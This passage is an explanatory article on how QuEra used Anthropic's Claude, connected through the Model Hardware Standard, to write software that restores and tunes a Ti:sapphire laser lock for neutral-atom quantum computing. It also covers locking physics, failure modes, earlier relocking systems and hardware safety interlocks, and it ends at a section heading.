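# How QuEra used Anthropic's Claude to automate laser recovery and tuning for a neutral-atom quantum computer

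## What QuEra announced, and what lasers do in a neutral-atom computer

On 27 August 2026 QuEra Computing, a Boston company that builds quantum computers out of single atoms, announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had written software to restore a laser's *lock*, the state in which feedback holds the laser at its target frequency. This is one of the maintenance jobs on QuEra's machines that depend most on experts, and the computer stops when the lock breaks. QuEra (2026) reported that Claude's program restored the lock in 695 of 700 timed trials, mostly in under six seconds, where an expert needs five to ten minutes. Claude then tuned the lock, and its settings matched those of an experienced specialist when measured on an independent instrument.

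The work took place on a testbed, a dedicated laser setup in a working QuEra lab. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that Claude had operational control of roughly $0.7 million of precision hardware there. The testbed used a Ti:sapphire laser, a widely tunable type whose light comes from a titanium-doped sapphire crystal. In August, QuEra had not yet run the program on a live quantum computer and described doing so as the next step. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* noted that the laser is one subsystem among many, so the pilot does not amount to autonomous maintenance of a whole machine.

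Claude wrote the recovery program, which is conventional software with fixed rules that an engineer can read line by line, and it runs without any AI. Gonzales (2026) made this distinction in *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, a report for the technology site eWeek, writing that Claude had produced "conventional, deterministic control software" and had not become the thing that continuously controls the laser. (Deterministic means that the same readings always lead to the same actions.) OODA Loop's *Claude-developed controller fixes quantum computer laser drift in seconds* was less precise and credited Claude itself with restoring the lock in the 695 trials. Anthropic's own description differs from QuEra's on where the laser system is. Anthropic placed it "inside its quantum machines", while QuEra describes a testbed. Tuning is different from recovery because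 the AI still takes part each time.

### How an atom becomes a qubit

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can also be in a *superposition*, a combination of 0 and 1 that gives one answer or the other only when someone measures it. Engineers can build qubits from superconducting circuits, particles of light or single atoms. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) describes the hope that quantum computers will make certain problems in chemistry, materials science and number theory tractable. Existing machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many of the algorithms that promise a practical advantage.

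A single atom makes a natural qubit because its electrons can occupy only certain energy levels, two of which can represent 0 and 1. QuEra uses rubidium-87. The atoms are neutral, meaning they have equal numbers of protons and electrons and so no net charge (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Electric fields cannot easily grip neutral atoms, so the machine has to hold them with light. Neutral atoms a few micrometres apart also barely affect one another. This makes it easy to keep many of them side by side, but the machine needs a special way to make them interact when a computation requires it.

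In QuEra's 256-qubit machine, Aquila, optics direct laser light of six wavelengths into a room-temperature glass vacuum cell about two centimetres in size, according to the company's white paper, *Aquila* (Wurtz, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

The first task is to cool the thin rubidium vapour in the cell. A set of lasers slows its atoms until they are within millionths of a degree of absolute zero. The lasers are tuned slightly below the frequency that the atoms absorb. An atom moving towards a beam meets the light at a slightly higher frequency, because of the same Doppler effect that raises the pitch of an approaching siren, so it absorbs more light from that beam. Each absorption gives the atom a small push backwards.

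Next, a laser forms *optical tweezers*, tightly focused beams that each draw an atom towards their brightest point. A liquid-crystal device, similar to the one in a presentation projector, splits the laser into hundreds of these traps, in whatever pattern the user chooses. Each trap catches an atom only about 60% of the time, so Aquila needs about 600 traps to fill a square array of 256 sites. A camera photographs the result, and a second, steerable set of tweezers moves spare atoms from the edges into the gaps. The finished array is narrower than three human hairs side by side.

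To run a computation, Aquila switches off the traps so that they do not disturb the atoms, and turns on the drive. The drive consists of two lasers, one deep red and one blue, which shine on the atoms from opposite directions. One photon from each laser together provide the energy to lift an atom's outermost electron from its lowest level, the ground state, to a very high level called a *Rydberg state*. The electron is then so far from the nucleus that the atom swells to about a thousand times its normal size and strongly affects its neighbours.

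The machine uses an effect called the Rydberg blockade to entangle its qubits, which means putting them into a joint state that can't be described one atom at a time. When two atoms are close together and one is in the Rydberg state, it shifts the corresponding level in the other. The laser light no longer matches that level, so the second atom stays in its original state. What happens to one atom therefore depends on the other.

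Aquila is an analog machine that uses the ground state and the Rydberg state as its 0 and 1. Its users choose where the atoms sit and how the drive changes over time, then let the whole array evolve, rather than running a sequence of separate logic operations, or gates. Gate-based machines usually keep the qubit in two closely spaced levels of the ground state, which in rubidium preserve their information for about a second, and excite atoms to the Rydberg state only briefly. Physics World's *Neutral-atom quantum computers are having a moment* describes one such gate, in which the machine brings two atoms near each other and one laser pulse takes an electron up to the Rydberg state and back.

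To read out the answer, Aquila switches its traps back on, and they recapture the atoms in the ground state and push away those in the Rydberg state. Another laser, the imaging laser, then makes the remaining atoms glow for the camera. Each gap in the picture marks an atom that had been in the Rydberg state. Because readout removes these atoms, Aquila rebuilds the array from scratch for every run and completes fewer than ten runs a second.

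### Which lasers need an exact frequency

These jobs differ considerably in how precise the laser's frequency must be. A tweezer depends mostly on power and focus, so its frequency can drift by many megahertz (millions of cycles per second) without much harm. Cooling and imaging need a more precise frequency because the atom has to absorb the light, and the absorption line that rubidium machines normally use is about six megahertz wide.

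The Rydberg drive has a much stricter frequency requirement, which Wurtz and colleagues put at about 10 kilohertz. The light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, so this is a few parts in a hundred billion. For the lasers that will drive *logical qubits*, groups of physical qubits used together to detect and correct errors, QuEra gives one kilohertz or better as an illustrative figure.

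The drive has to be so exact because each pulse must turn the qubit through a chosen angle, part or all of the way from 0 to 1. The result depends on the pulse's strength and length and on how closely the light is tuned to the atom. If the laser is slightly off frequency, the rotation is slightly wrong. If the frequency also jitters, the error varies from pulse to pulse, and no fixed correction will remove it.

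Researchers recognised the effect of laser noise rather late. For years the fidelity of two-qubit operations with neutral atoms, or how close an operation comes to the ideal one, hovered around 80%, the Princeton physicist Jeff Thompson told Optics & Photonics News. Few people took the atoms seriously for gate-based computing. Then in 2018 the groups of Antoine Browaeys in France and Mikhail Lukin at Harvard analysed how laser noise affected the gates. By late 2023 Lukin's group, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and QuEra, had reached 99.5%. Lower laser noise accounted for only part of the improvement, since the group had also adopted a faster pulse sequence that gave the atoms less time to decay. The same experiment applied its gate to 60 qubits at once with a single pulse. Controlling many qubits together is a great strength of the platform, but it also means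 that a laser at the wrong frequency affects every atom it illuminates.

A bad laser can also be hard to spot. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) reported that physicists at JILA, a research institute in Boulder, found an unexpected spike of noise while their laser seemed to be running correctly. Someone had accidentally switched off a device that keeps vibration away from the cavity, the optical reference for the laser's frequency. Max Frankel, a graduate student on the project, concluded that "atomic measurement should have the final word".

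QuEra's pilot involved a demanding type of laser. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the case studies on Anthropic's site, describes the Ti:sapphire laser as the one that manipulates the qubits. QuEra says the pilot's second wavelength is directly relevant to the gates its machines run. QuEra's two accounts don't give a number for either wavelength.

### The agent and the two companies

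Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text and can write text and computer code. When used as a chatbot, it answers a message and waits for the next one. An *agent* is such a model working toward a goal in a loop with tools. It issues a command, reads the result and decides on its next step, for hours if necessary. Anthropic gives an example from its own trials with a different laser task. Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how far the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had worked out how the adjustments affected the beam's position. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser in a single command, with no further reasoning by the model.

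At QuEra, the commands went through the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that lets agents operate physical devices. Anthropic began MHS together with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's (HHMI) Janelia Research Campus.

Six founders, including Lukin and the physicist Vladan Vuletić, started QuEra in 2018 to turn neutral-atom research at Harvard and MIT into working machines. The company has since delivered a 260-qubit gate-based computer to Japan. Outside users mostly know QuEra through Aquila, which they can rent on Amazon Braket, Amazon's quantum computing cloud service. Aquila is available more than 99% of the time. Before Claude was involved, QuEra had automated recovery from common laser disturbances, but rarer and more severe failures still required an expert's judgement.

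Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells access to them. By August 2026 it was preparing a stock-market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic AI tool conducts physical scientific experiments*. Fortune (2026) called MHS the company's first move into "physical AI", meaning AI connected to physical equipment. Lukin, who belongs to both Harvard and QuEra, later collaborated on the circuit-design work that Anthropic published in October.

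It is unknown which Claude model did the work. QuEra and Anthropic both wrote only "Claude" in their announcements, and noze's summary of the case study mentions fresh "instances" of Claude without a version. We can't tell from the dates either. QuEra began using MHS in the spring, and *Claude Fable 5 brings Mythos to the masses* (Kampman, 2026) reported the release of a new top model on 9 June, well before the announcement. The pilot may have used an older model, the new one, or both in turn, so it is hard to say how much the result depended on having the most capable model at the time.

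### The order of events

QuEra deployed MHS in the spring of 2026 and set up a task force drawn from several of its teams. The task force started with laser recovery, which took weeks. Claude experimented on the testbed and wrote and revised the program, while engineers set the scope, reviewed each step and decided what would count as proof.

Once the lock was recovering reliably, the team had Claude adjust the feedback settings to reduce the noise. Finally, Claude found the operating settings for the second wavelength from scratch in one unattended overnight run, a job that QuEra says normally takes weeks of hands-on work. QuEra published the results on 27 August, the same day Anthropic opened MHS to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers.

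## How a laser is held at its frequency, loses it and is brought back

A laser's frequency depends on the length of the path light travels between its mirrors. Temperature, air pressure and vibration change that length slightly all day, so the frequency drifts unless it is corrected. QuEra's illustrative limit of ±1 kilohertz (kHz) allows almost no drift.

A Ti:sapphire crystal amplifies light best at a wavelength λ near 800 nanometres (nm). With c for the speed of light, the frequency ν there is

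ν = c/λ = (3 × 10⁸ m/s) ÷ (8 × 10⁻⁷ m) ≈ 3.75 × 10¹⁴ Hz.

One kilohertz divided by this is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹², or 3 parts in a trillion. The matching change in wavelength is

Δλ = λ²Δν/c = (8 × 10⁻⁷ m)² × (10³ Hz) ÷ (3 × 10⁸ m/s) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ m,

which is 2 × 10⁻⁹ nm. QuEra gives about half that, 0.000000001 nm, and noze puts the required stability at roughly one part in a trillion. For figures meant as illustrations, the agreement is good enough. The light path inside the laser has to keep its length to the same fraction. If the path is a metre long, that means about 3 picometres, roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom. No mirror mount is that steady, so the laser needs continuous measurement and continuous correction.

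### Turning a frequency error into a voltage

The measurement compares the laser with a reference cavity, two mirrors that face each other at a very stable distance. Light builds up between them only if a whole number of half-wavelengths fits into the gap. The cavity lets light through at these frequencies, called resonances, and reflects nearly all light at others. In a doctoral thesis from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Qubit Control with a Quadrupole-transition in Cs Atoms*, Scott (2025) describes the cavities that a neutral-atom group uses for its Ti:sapphire lasers. They are made of a material that barely expands with heat, and they sit at a controlled temperature in a vacuum maintained by a vibration-free pump. The resonances of a cavity of length L are c/2L apart, where c is the speed of light. For a 10-centimetre cavity, that is 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.5 billion cycles per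 second.

The light that comes through dims whichever way the laser drifts, so its brightness, though the easiest thing to monitor, can reveal an error but not which way to correct it. Laser physicists usually get the direction from the reflected light, using the Pound–Drever–Hall method.

First, an electro-optic modulator, a crystal whose refractive index changes with voltage, shakes the phase of the beam at a radio frequency. The Wisconsin group uses 12 megahertz (MHz) for one laser and 80 MHz for another. The beam then contains the original frequency, called the carrier, and a weaker *sideband* on either side of it. The sidebands are too far from the resonance to enter the cavity, so they bounce off. The carrier does enter, and part of it leaks back out through the front mirror. On the way it picks up a phase shift whose sign depends on whether the carrier lies above or below the resonance.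 A detector catches the returning carrier together with the sidebands, and they beat against each other at the modulation frequency. Electronics compare this beat with the original modulation and produce a voltage, the error signal. Near the resonance it follows

V = V₀ · 2x/(1 + x²), where x = (ν − ν₀)/(γ/2).

Here ν₀ is the frequency of the resonance, γ is its width and V₀ is the largest voltage the signal reaches. The voltage is positive when the laser's frequency is too high and negative when it is too low, or the reverse, depending on the wiring. Near ν₀, the curve is steep and almost straight as it crosses zero.

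Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pound-Drever-Hall Feedforward for Trapped-Ion Optical Qubits*, used a cavity whose resonance is 1 kHz wide. At that width, a laser 100 Hz too high gives a signal of +0.38 V₀, and one 100 Hz too low gives −0.38 V₀. The signal peaks at an error of 500 Hz and falls to a hundredth of V₀ at 100 kHz. A laser that is far off therefore gives nearly the same reading as one that is exactly right, which causes much of the trouble when a lock breaks.

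### Pushing the laser back

A controller converts the error signal e(t) into a correction u(t), which drives whatever adjusts the laser. Its usual form has three terms:

u(t) = K_P · e(t) + K_I · ∫ e(t) dt + K_D · de(t)/dt.

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are the gains, and tuning a lock largely means choosing them. The proportional term responds to the current error. It can't completely remove a steady drift, because its output falls to zero when the error does. The integral term adds up past errors and keeps changing until the error averages zero, so it corrects for slow changes such as a warming room. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. It can damp an overshoot, but it also amplifies fast noise, and many laser locks omit it.

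The correction also needs the right sign, or it drives the laser away from the resonance. Scott finds the sign by sweeping the laser across the resonance with the feedback off, which briefly lights up the cavity, and then switching on a strong proportional term. If the flash lasts longer than before, the sign is right.

Every correction arrives slightly late because the light, the electronics and the moving parts all take time. The delay hardly matters for slow errors, but at some higher frequency it amounts to half a cycle, and the correction then adds to the error instead of cancelling it. The feedback therefore amplifies noise near that frequency, producing a pair of peaks in the laser's spectrum called *servo bumps*, typically between about 100 kHz and 1 MHz from the carrier. Raising the gain suppresses slow noise better but tends to make the bumps worse. This compromise gets harder when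 several feedback loops act on the same laser, as in QuEra's system, which has twelve feedback parameters.

### What the remaining noise does to a gate

A laser can therefore stay locked for hours and still spoil the gates. The damage depends on where its noise lies in relation to the *Rabi frequency*, the rate at which the laser turns a qubit from 0 to 1 and back. Noise much faster or slower than this partly averages out. Noise at the same rate pushes the qubit the same way on every turn, so the errors build up. Gao and colleagues derive a simple rule for long pulses:

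1/T₂ = S(Ω)/4,

where T₂ is the time in which the oscillation between 0 and 1 dies away, Ω is the Rabi frequency and S(Ω) is the strength of the laser's frequency noise there.

They then measured the effect on a single barium ion in Singapore. Their laser had a servo bump 132 kHz from the carrier. To reduce it, they took the error left after locking, inverted it, delayed it with 325 metres of cable and applied it to a second modulator behind the laser. This weakened the bump by up to 15 decibels, a factor of about 30. With the ion's Rabi frequency set close to the bump, the correction raised T₂ from 3.69 to 21.73 microseconds. A pulse meant to fully flip the ion succeeded 64% of the time without the correction and 87% with it. At a Rabi frequency of about 345 kHz, away from the bump, the correction made very little difference.

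Gao and colleagues deliberately chose the worst operating conditions and used an ion, a charged atom, but the same mechanism affects neutral atoms. In simulations for *Rydberg mediated entanglement in a two-dimensional neutral atom qubit array* (2019), pulse errors were largest when the bump's distance from the carrier was comparable to the Rabi frequency. Rydberg lasers typically drive atoms at a Rabi frequency of about 1 MHz, and servo bumps tend to be close to that distance from the carrier.

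Other errors can still be larger than those from laser noise. In *Qubit syndrome measurements with a high fidelity Rb-Cs Rydberg gate* (2026), Miles, Lichtman and colleagues reached a fidelity of 0.975 for a gate between a rubidium and a caesium atom. Their leading errors were unwanted scattering of light, uneven laser power and decay of the Rydberg state. Scott likewise calculated that laser noise was not what limited the fidelity of the Wisconsin group's entangled pairs to 95.5%. Laser noise matters more as the target fidelity rises. *Benchmarking and fidelity response theory of high-fidelity Rydberg entangling gates* (2024) predicts that a fidelity of 0.999 is within reach if the laser noise is filtered and the Rabi frequency is raised to 10 MHz. Raising the Rabi frequency helps because the error from frequency noise is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the Rabi frequency.

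One way to filter a laser is to use only the light that has passed through the reference cavity. In *High-fidelity control and entanglement of Rydberg atom qubits* (2018), this cut the noise near 1 MHz at least fourfold. However, Yan, Lannig and colleagues note in *A High-Power Clock Laser Spectrally Tailored for High-Fidelity Quantum State Engineering* (2025) that strong light inside such a cavity can make it thermally unstable and damage the mirror coatings. The filtered beam is therefore often weak, and a second laser has to amplify it. *Laser Systems for High Fidelity Control and Entanglement of Neutral Atomic Qubits* (2023) describes a system that avoids the second laser by starting with a Ti:sapphire laser, which produces little fast noise. This is a strong reason to use a Ti:sapphire laser, even though it is complicated to keep on frequency.

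### The layers of a Ti:sapphire laser

The crystal in a Ti:sapphire laser amplifies a broad range of wavelengths, so by itself it does little to select one frequency. The laser's own mirrors form a cavity with a long series of allowed frequencies, called *modes*, spaced like the teeth of a comb. Several optical elements inside the laser select one mode.

The coarsest is the birefringent filter, a crystal plate that changes the polarisation of light by an amount that depends on wavelength. Light of the wrong wavelength loses some power on each trip around the laser. The next is the etalon, a thin piece of glass whose two faces act as a weak cavity. According to *Paraxial fluid of light in hot atomic vapors* (2020), the filter in the SolsTiS, a commercial Ti:sapphire laser, passes a group of modes and the etalon selects one of them. An electronic circuit then keeps the etalon centred on that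 mode as the laser drifts. Finally, a piezo, a ceramic that changes length under voltage, moves one of the mirrors to shift the chosen mode's frequency smoothly up or down.

The piezo tunes the laser smoothly, while the filter and the etalon tune it in steps. Both rely on interference, so a plate that passes one frequency well also passes others at regular intervals. In another commercial model, the MBR, turning the birefringent filter tunes the laser in jumps of 225 GHz, according to *Quantum correlations by four-wave-mixing in atomic vapor. Theory and Experiments* (2011). The etalon, half a millimetre thick, does the finer tuning within each jump. By the formula above, 225 GHz is about half a nanometre at 800 nm. That is more than 200 million times the ±1 kHz tolerance, so a single step in the wrong direction takes the laser far from the frequency the atoms need.

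QuEra compares the laser's frequency to a ball on a tilting surface with dips. Each dip represents a frequency at which the laser runs stably, and the coarse elements determine where the dips are. In normal operation, the ball stays in one dip and the piezo makes only small adjustments.

No single adjustment has both a wide range and a fast response, so these lasers use several together. Scott gives figures for the SolsTiS, the laser the Wisconsin group uses in its gates. A slow piezo covers more than 1 GHz but can't follow changes faster than about 50 Hz. A fast piezo covers 100 MHz and responds up to 100 kHz. A modulator inside the laser has a very small range but corrects noise up to 10 MHz. The slow piezo doesn't improve the fine quality of the lock, but without it, ordinary drift pushes the fast piezo to the end of its range within about five minutes.

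### How the lock breaks

According to Scott, a laser can lose its lock when temperature, pressure or humidity slowly drifts until an actuator, one of the parts that adjust the laser, reaches the end of its range. A sudden shock, such as someone dropping a wrench, can also break the lock. Much smaller disturbances can do the same at a frequency where the feedback is barely stable, so Scott suggests finding a lock's weak points by playing a quiet tone from a phone app near the laser. Stronger feedback helps the lock survive a shock, but it often produces larger servo bumps, so the most robust setting is unlikely to be the least noisy.

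When a jolt moves the laser's frequency outside the narrow range of the error signal, the voltage drops back towards zero. The controller then receives the same input as it would from a perfect lock, apart from small offsets and noise. Its integral term adds up these offsets and noise and can drive the piezo to the limit of its range, an effect called windup. This pushes the laser further from its target frequency than the jolt did.

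In a *mode hop*, the laser jumps to a different tooth of the comb. This happens when a disturbance shifts the filter, the etalon or the mirrors relative to one another until another mode loses less light than the current one. The laser may stay in the new mode even after the disturbance is undone, because the running mode uses up energy stored in the crystal and leaves less for the others. The circuit that adjusts the etalon to track the old mode will also track the new one just as well.

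The fine feedback can't shift the laser's frequency far enough to undo a mode hop. Scott writes that mode hops are "never going to be fixable with a lockbox", the box of electronics that runs the feedback. They become more likely away from the crystal's best wavelength. One of the Wisconsin group's gate lasers runs at 1,040 nm, where the crystal's gain is almost ten times lower than at 800 nm, and that laser hops more readily.

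The reference cavity also has resonances at the wrong frequencies. If the laser lands near one of them, the feedback can lock onto it. The error signal then looks normal, the cavity transmits light and the frequency is steady, even though it is wrong. This is called a wrong-mode lock. A related failure occurs because the cavity can hold light in several spatial patterns, each with its own frequency. Scott's 1,040 nm laser normally locks to one of these patterns but often ends up in a neighbouring one. The transmitted light may even get slightly brighter when this happens, so an alarm triggered by a drop in brightness won't go off.

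Only a measurement of the absolute wavelength reveals the mistake, because any reference cavity has many resonances and the lock doesn't show which one the laser is on. The resonances are very steady, but they can also drift over long periods. Isichenko, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-laser stabilization with an atomic-disciplined photonic integrated resonator*, locked a laser to a cavity on a chip and found that it drifted too much for atomic experiments. Locking the cavity to a rubidium absorption line, whose frequency is the same everywhere, made the laser about a hundred times steadier over one second. Chip cavities drift far more than large isolated ones.

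That check can be fairly crude. The Wisconsin group uses an inexpensive wavemeter, an instrument that measures wavelength, with a resolution of 100 MHz, which is 100,000 times coarser than QuEra's 1 kHz. But matching resonances in the 10-centimetre cavity are 1.5 GHz apart, so the wavemeter can tell one from the next, and the cavity provides the fine precision. The wavemeter drifts during the day, so while the laser is properly locked, the group's software keeps saving the current reading as the new target.

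### Bringing the laser back by hand

QuEra outlines the recovery from a mode hop, and Scott's description of a similar laser fills in the handling of the feedback. An operator works through it in this order:

1. **Recognise the fault.** The light coming through the reference cavity and the reading of the wavemeter together narrow it down. If the cavity is dark but the wavelength has hardly changed, something may have blocked the beam or jolted the table, and the coarse elements are probably still in place. If the wavelength has jumped, the laser has hopped. The operator switches off the feedback and clears the integral term, since whatever it has accumulated would throw off the next attempt.

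2. **Sweep the coarse element past its threshold.** Moving it back to its old position may achieve nothing, because the laser stays in the wrong mode. The operator has to go beyond that position, until the wrong mode loses so much light that the laser leaves it.

3. **Ease back.** The overshoot that dislodged the laser will carry it past the target if it lasts too long. QuEra stresses that the operator must back off quickly.

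4. **Capture the mode.** The laser should now settle in the right dip. Fine adjustment with the piezo brings it to the resonance of the reference cavity, which lights up.

5. **Engage the feedback.** In Scott's procedure the fast feedback comes on first. If it holds, the slow feedback follows and takes over the drift. If it fails, the search for the resonance starts again.

6. **Check the absolute wavelength.** A bright cavity and a quiet error signal are not enough, for the reasons above. If the wavelength is wrong, the operator returns to the coarse element.

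At QuEra, this five-to-ten-minute job traditionally fell to one expert who knew the lasers well and had to drive to the lab if a lock broke at night. The steps are simple to write down, but it takes skill to judge how far to sweep, when to back off and which element is causing the problem, and the answers change as the laser warms up or ages.

### Automatic relocking before the pilot

Laboratories have automated parts of this job for years, and automation works better on simpler lasers. The simplest case is a laser with one thing to adjust. *An auto-locking ultra-stable laser with sub-hertz linewidth* (2022) describes a laser that relocked 157 times in a test where its builders repeatedly cut the light. A newer design, in *A Field-Deployable 2U Ultra-Stable Laser with Sub-Hertz Linewidth* (2026), scans the voltage on a piezo until the light from the cavity passes a threshold, then turns on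 the feedback. In about 100 trials, the median recovery time was 1.14 seconds, and 98% of recoveries took at most 1.5 seconds.

A trapped-ion group at the Swiss university ETH Zürich built an even faster system on a small electronics board from Red Pitaya, which reported the results on its own blog in *Autonomous Sub-100ms Laser Relocking in Trapped-Ion Quantum Experiments*. The system watches the light transmitted by a cavity as well as the error signal, because the error can be zero even when the laser isn't locked. When the transmission falls below a threshold, the controller freezes its integral term to prevent windup. It then sweeps the piezo back and forth over a small range, doubling the range each time until the resonance appears. Once it finds the resonance, it moves the piezo smoothly to that voltage and switches the feedback back on. When the group knocked the table or blocked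 the beam, the system consistently recovered in under 100 milliseconds.

The ETH test used a frequency-doubling cavity, which halves the wavelength of a laser's light and has a single piezo to adjust. The cavity is easier to relock than the laser itself. If it settles on a different resonance, it still receives light of the right frequency and produces the right output. The Wisconsin group also has a doubling cavity, and Scott reports that its relocking program searches for any light at the output rather than for a particular mode.

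Some automatic systems do recover from mode hops. *A low maintenance Sr optical lattice clock* (2016) describes one for diode lasers in a strontium atomic clock. When the normal feedback can't recover from a hop, the system ramps the piezo while reading the frequency from a wavemeter. It then changes the laser's current by a suitable step to move the hop-free range towards the target frequency. So automatic recovery from a mode hop was possible ten years before QuEra's pilot, though on lasers with two adjustments and no birefringent filter.

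The Wisconsin system addresses the problem most like QuEra's. The group wanted its quantum computer to run overnight, so Abraham Scott, a colleague of the thesis's author, wrote software to relock the Ti:sapphire gate lasers. For the 1,040 nm laser, the software checks the brightness of the light from the reference cavity, a camera image of the pattern that light forms, and the wavemeter reading. Together, these checks detect when the laser has locked to a neighbouring pattern, which brightness alone would miss. When a check fails, the program clears the integral terms and scans the slow piezo until both the pattern and the wavelength are right. It then turns on the fast feedback, checks the lock, turns on the slow feedback and checks again. If anything goes wrong, it repeats the whole sequence.

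This works as long as the laser has stayed in the right mode. Scott names mode hops as one of the system's main limitations, and says that a laser that hops every time it unlocks would need more complicated scanning. The simpler scan is enough for the SolsTiS because it seldom hops while its pump laser, which supplies its energy, is well aligned. The scan still has to be slow, because if the piezo moves too quickly, the etalon can no longer follow and the fault gets worse.

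A program can tune a laser that has a single piezo by sweeping one voltage and stopping at the first bright peak. A Ti:sapphire laser is harder because the program may have to set the filter, the etalon and the piezo, and a change to one can upset another. Stopping at the first peak is also unreliable, because the laser can lock at the wrong frequency. One 225 GHz jump of the kind the MBR makes spans 150 of the 1.5 GHz intervals in a 10-centimetre reference cavity, and each interval contains a convincing false lock. A recorded list of good positions helps only until the temperature shifts them. QuEra's engineers had already tried to script the expert's procedure by hand, and by noze's account the script succeeded 58% of the time.

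## Connecting an AI agent to the laser

To do better than the hand-written script, Claude had to try things on the laser and see what happened. A laser system usually combines instruments from several makers, each with its own software, and an agent has to command all of them without breaking any. QuEra connected Claude to the laser through the Model Hardware Standard.

The elmerdata.ai blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* traces MHS to a method that Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia, used for microscopes. Bast put the state of a whole microscope rig into one shared dictionary, a table in memory that every program can consult. The MHS standard grew out of this method when Bast began working with Alek Kemeny of Anthropic.

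In *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026), Bast says that anyone who wanted a microscope's camera and stage to work together had to write custom software for that pair, and that connecting a complicated experiment could take weeks. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, point out that n agents and m instruments need up to n × m separate connections, but only n + m if they all share one interface. For 5 agents and 20 instruments, that is 25 connections instead of 100. At Janelia, the operator of one rig had to start seven programs from different vendors in a fixed order. According to noze, adding a camera to that rig used to take days and takes minutes with MHS.

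### From device to agent

An engineer starts by writing a driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver reduces the device's functions to a few basic commands. "Read" gets a value, such as a temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also lists the device on the network in a standard format so agents and other devices can find it.

Next, the engineer adds tags, which are notes in ordinary language about things the code doesn't show. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which matters for moving the arm safely but may appear only in a paper manual. Users can write the tags themselves or have an agent interview them about their equipment.

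The driver then turns the tags into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. With this file, an agent can operate a device it has never used before. QuEra has a similar rule for AI agents that work on its machines' control code. QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* calls this rule "context before access" and compares the agent to a strong engineer who has just joined the team.

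Finally, the agent gets access to the device, and MHS offers three routes:

- **The Model Context Protocol (MCP)** is a general way of connecting AI models to software, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called a server offers the model a list of tools, each with a description and a definition of the inputs it takes. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the command and returns the result. This suits single steps that need some thought, such as moving the etalon slightly and checking how the wavelength changed.
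- **The command line** lets the agent type commands as text, as an engineer would in a terminal. It is convenient for quick checks and for starting scripts.
- **Code files** let the agent chain many driver commands into a program, which then runs without it.

Fast work goes into code files because a language model is slow. If the model takes three seconds to read a result and choose the next command, a 100 kHz disturbance goes through 300,000 cycles in that time, so no agent could do the job of the laser's feedback loop. That loop reacts within microseconds, and QuEra says Claude's code supervises it rather than running inside it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same arrangement for larger systems, in which shared interfaces coordinate the devices and each device keeps its own local feedback.

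Recovery is slower than the feedback but still too fast for a model to reason through step by step. If the model paused to think between sweeping the coarse element and backing off, the laser could run past its target. A script avoids that pause because the two steps are consecutive lines of code. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) adds that a script costs less to run than a model that reasons about each adjustment.

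### What the agent reads and sets on the laser

To recover the laser, an agent has to read the reference cavity's signal and the absolute wavelength, set the birefringent filter, the etalon and the piezo, and switch the feedback off and on. To tune it, the agent also has to set the twelve feedback parameters.

An engineer might describe such a laser with the following entry. Its format and numbers are invented because neither the MHS format nor QuEra's own entry is public.

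```
ILLUSTRATIVE DRIVER ENTRY

device: Ti:sapphire laser

read
  cavity_signal         0 to 1 (near 1 when light fills the cavity)
  wavelength            nm, from the wavemeter

write
  birefringent_filter   0 to 20,000 motor steps
  etalon                0 to 10 V
  piezo                 0 to 100 V
  feedback              on or off
  feedback_parameters   twelve values, each with its own range

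notes
  Move the piezo slowly. The etalon cannot follow fast changes.
  A bright cavity does not prove that the frequency is right.
  Always check the wavelength as well.

interlocks
  No movement of the birefringent filter while feedback is on.
  No pump light while the cooling is off.

emergency stop
  Close the shutter and switch off the pump laser.
```

The notes contain expert knowledge that is missing from the commands. A command to set the piezo to 60 volts is valid whether the voltage changes in a millisecond or over a second, but on a laser like Scott's the faster change can make the fault worse. Similarly, the command that reads the cavity signal includes no warning about wrong-mode locks.

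### Protecting the hardware from the agent

Claude controlled about $0.7 million of hardware, sometimes overnight with nobody in the building, so protecting it could not depend on Claude's judgement. Under MHS, each device has its own declared safety limits, and QuEra says agents work within them by default. The limits are enforced at the hardware interface, independently of the model, so a forbidden command should fail even if Claude concludes that it is a good idea.

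QuEra's two accounts mention bounds, interlocks and emergency stops but don't list the ones QuEra set. These safeguards could prevent different kinds of damage on a laser of this type.

A *bound* is the range within which an agent may set a value. Too high a voltage can crack a piezo, and too much light can damage the mirror coatings of a reference cavity. Bounds on the voltage and optical power would prevent both kinds of damage.

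An *interlock* blocks an action unless some other condition holds. It covers commands that are safe in one situation and harmful in another, which a fixed range of allowed values can't distinguish. For example, full pump power is normal while the cooling is running but could overheat the crystal without it.

An *emergency stop* shuts the equipment down at once. It is meant for events that no rule covers, such as a coolant leak or a person reaching into the beam.

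MBF Bioscience, which makes the ScanImage software that runs many laser-scanning microscopes, describes an MHS driver it is testing for ScanImage. The driver checks the whole configuration before a scan can begin, and lets an agent change only a short list of settings during the scan. Its emergency stop goes straight to the hardware. Software often queues commands, and a stop command at the back of the queue would take effect only after the commands it was supposed to prevent. The driver also will not work unless someone has properly commissioned the microscope software.

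These protections work only if the description is correct. If an engineer enters a limit of 150 volts for a piezo rated at 100, a driver that takes its limit from that entry will allow 150. The same applies when an agent compiles the description from an interview. Someone who knows the device still has to check the limits before the agent starts work.

### Carnegie Mellon's six faults

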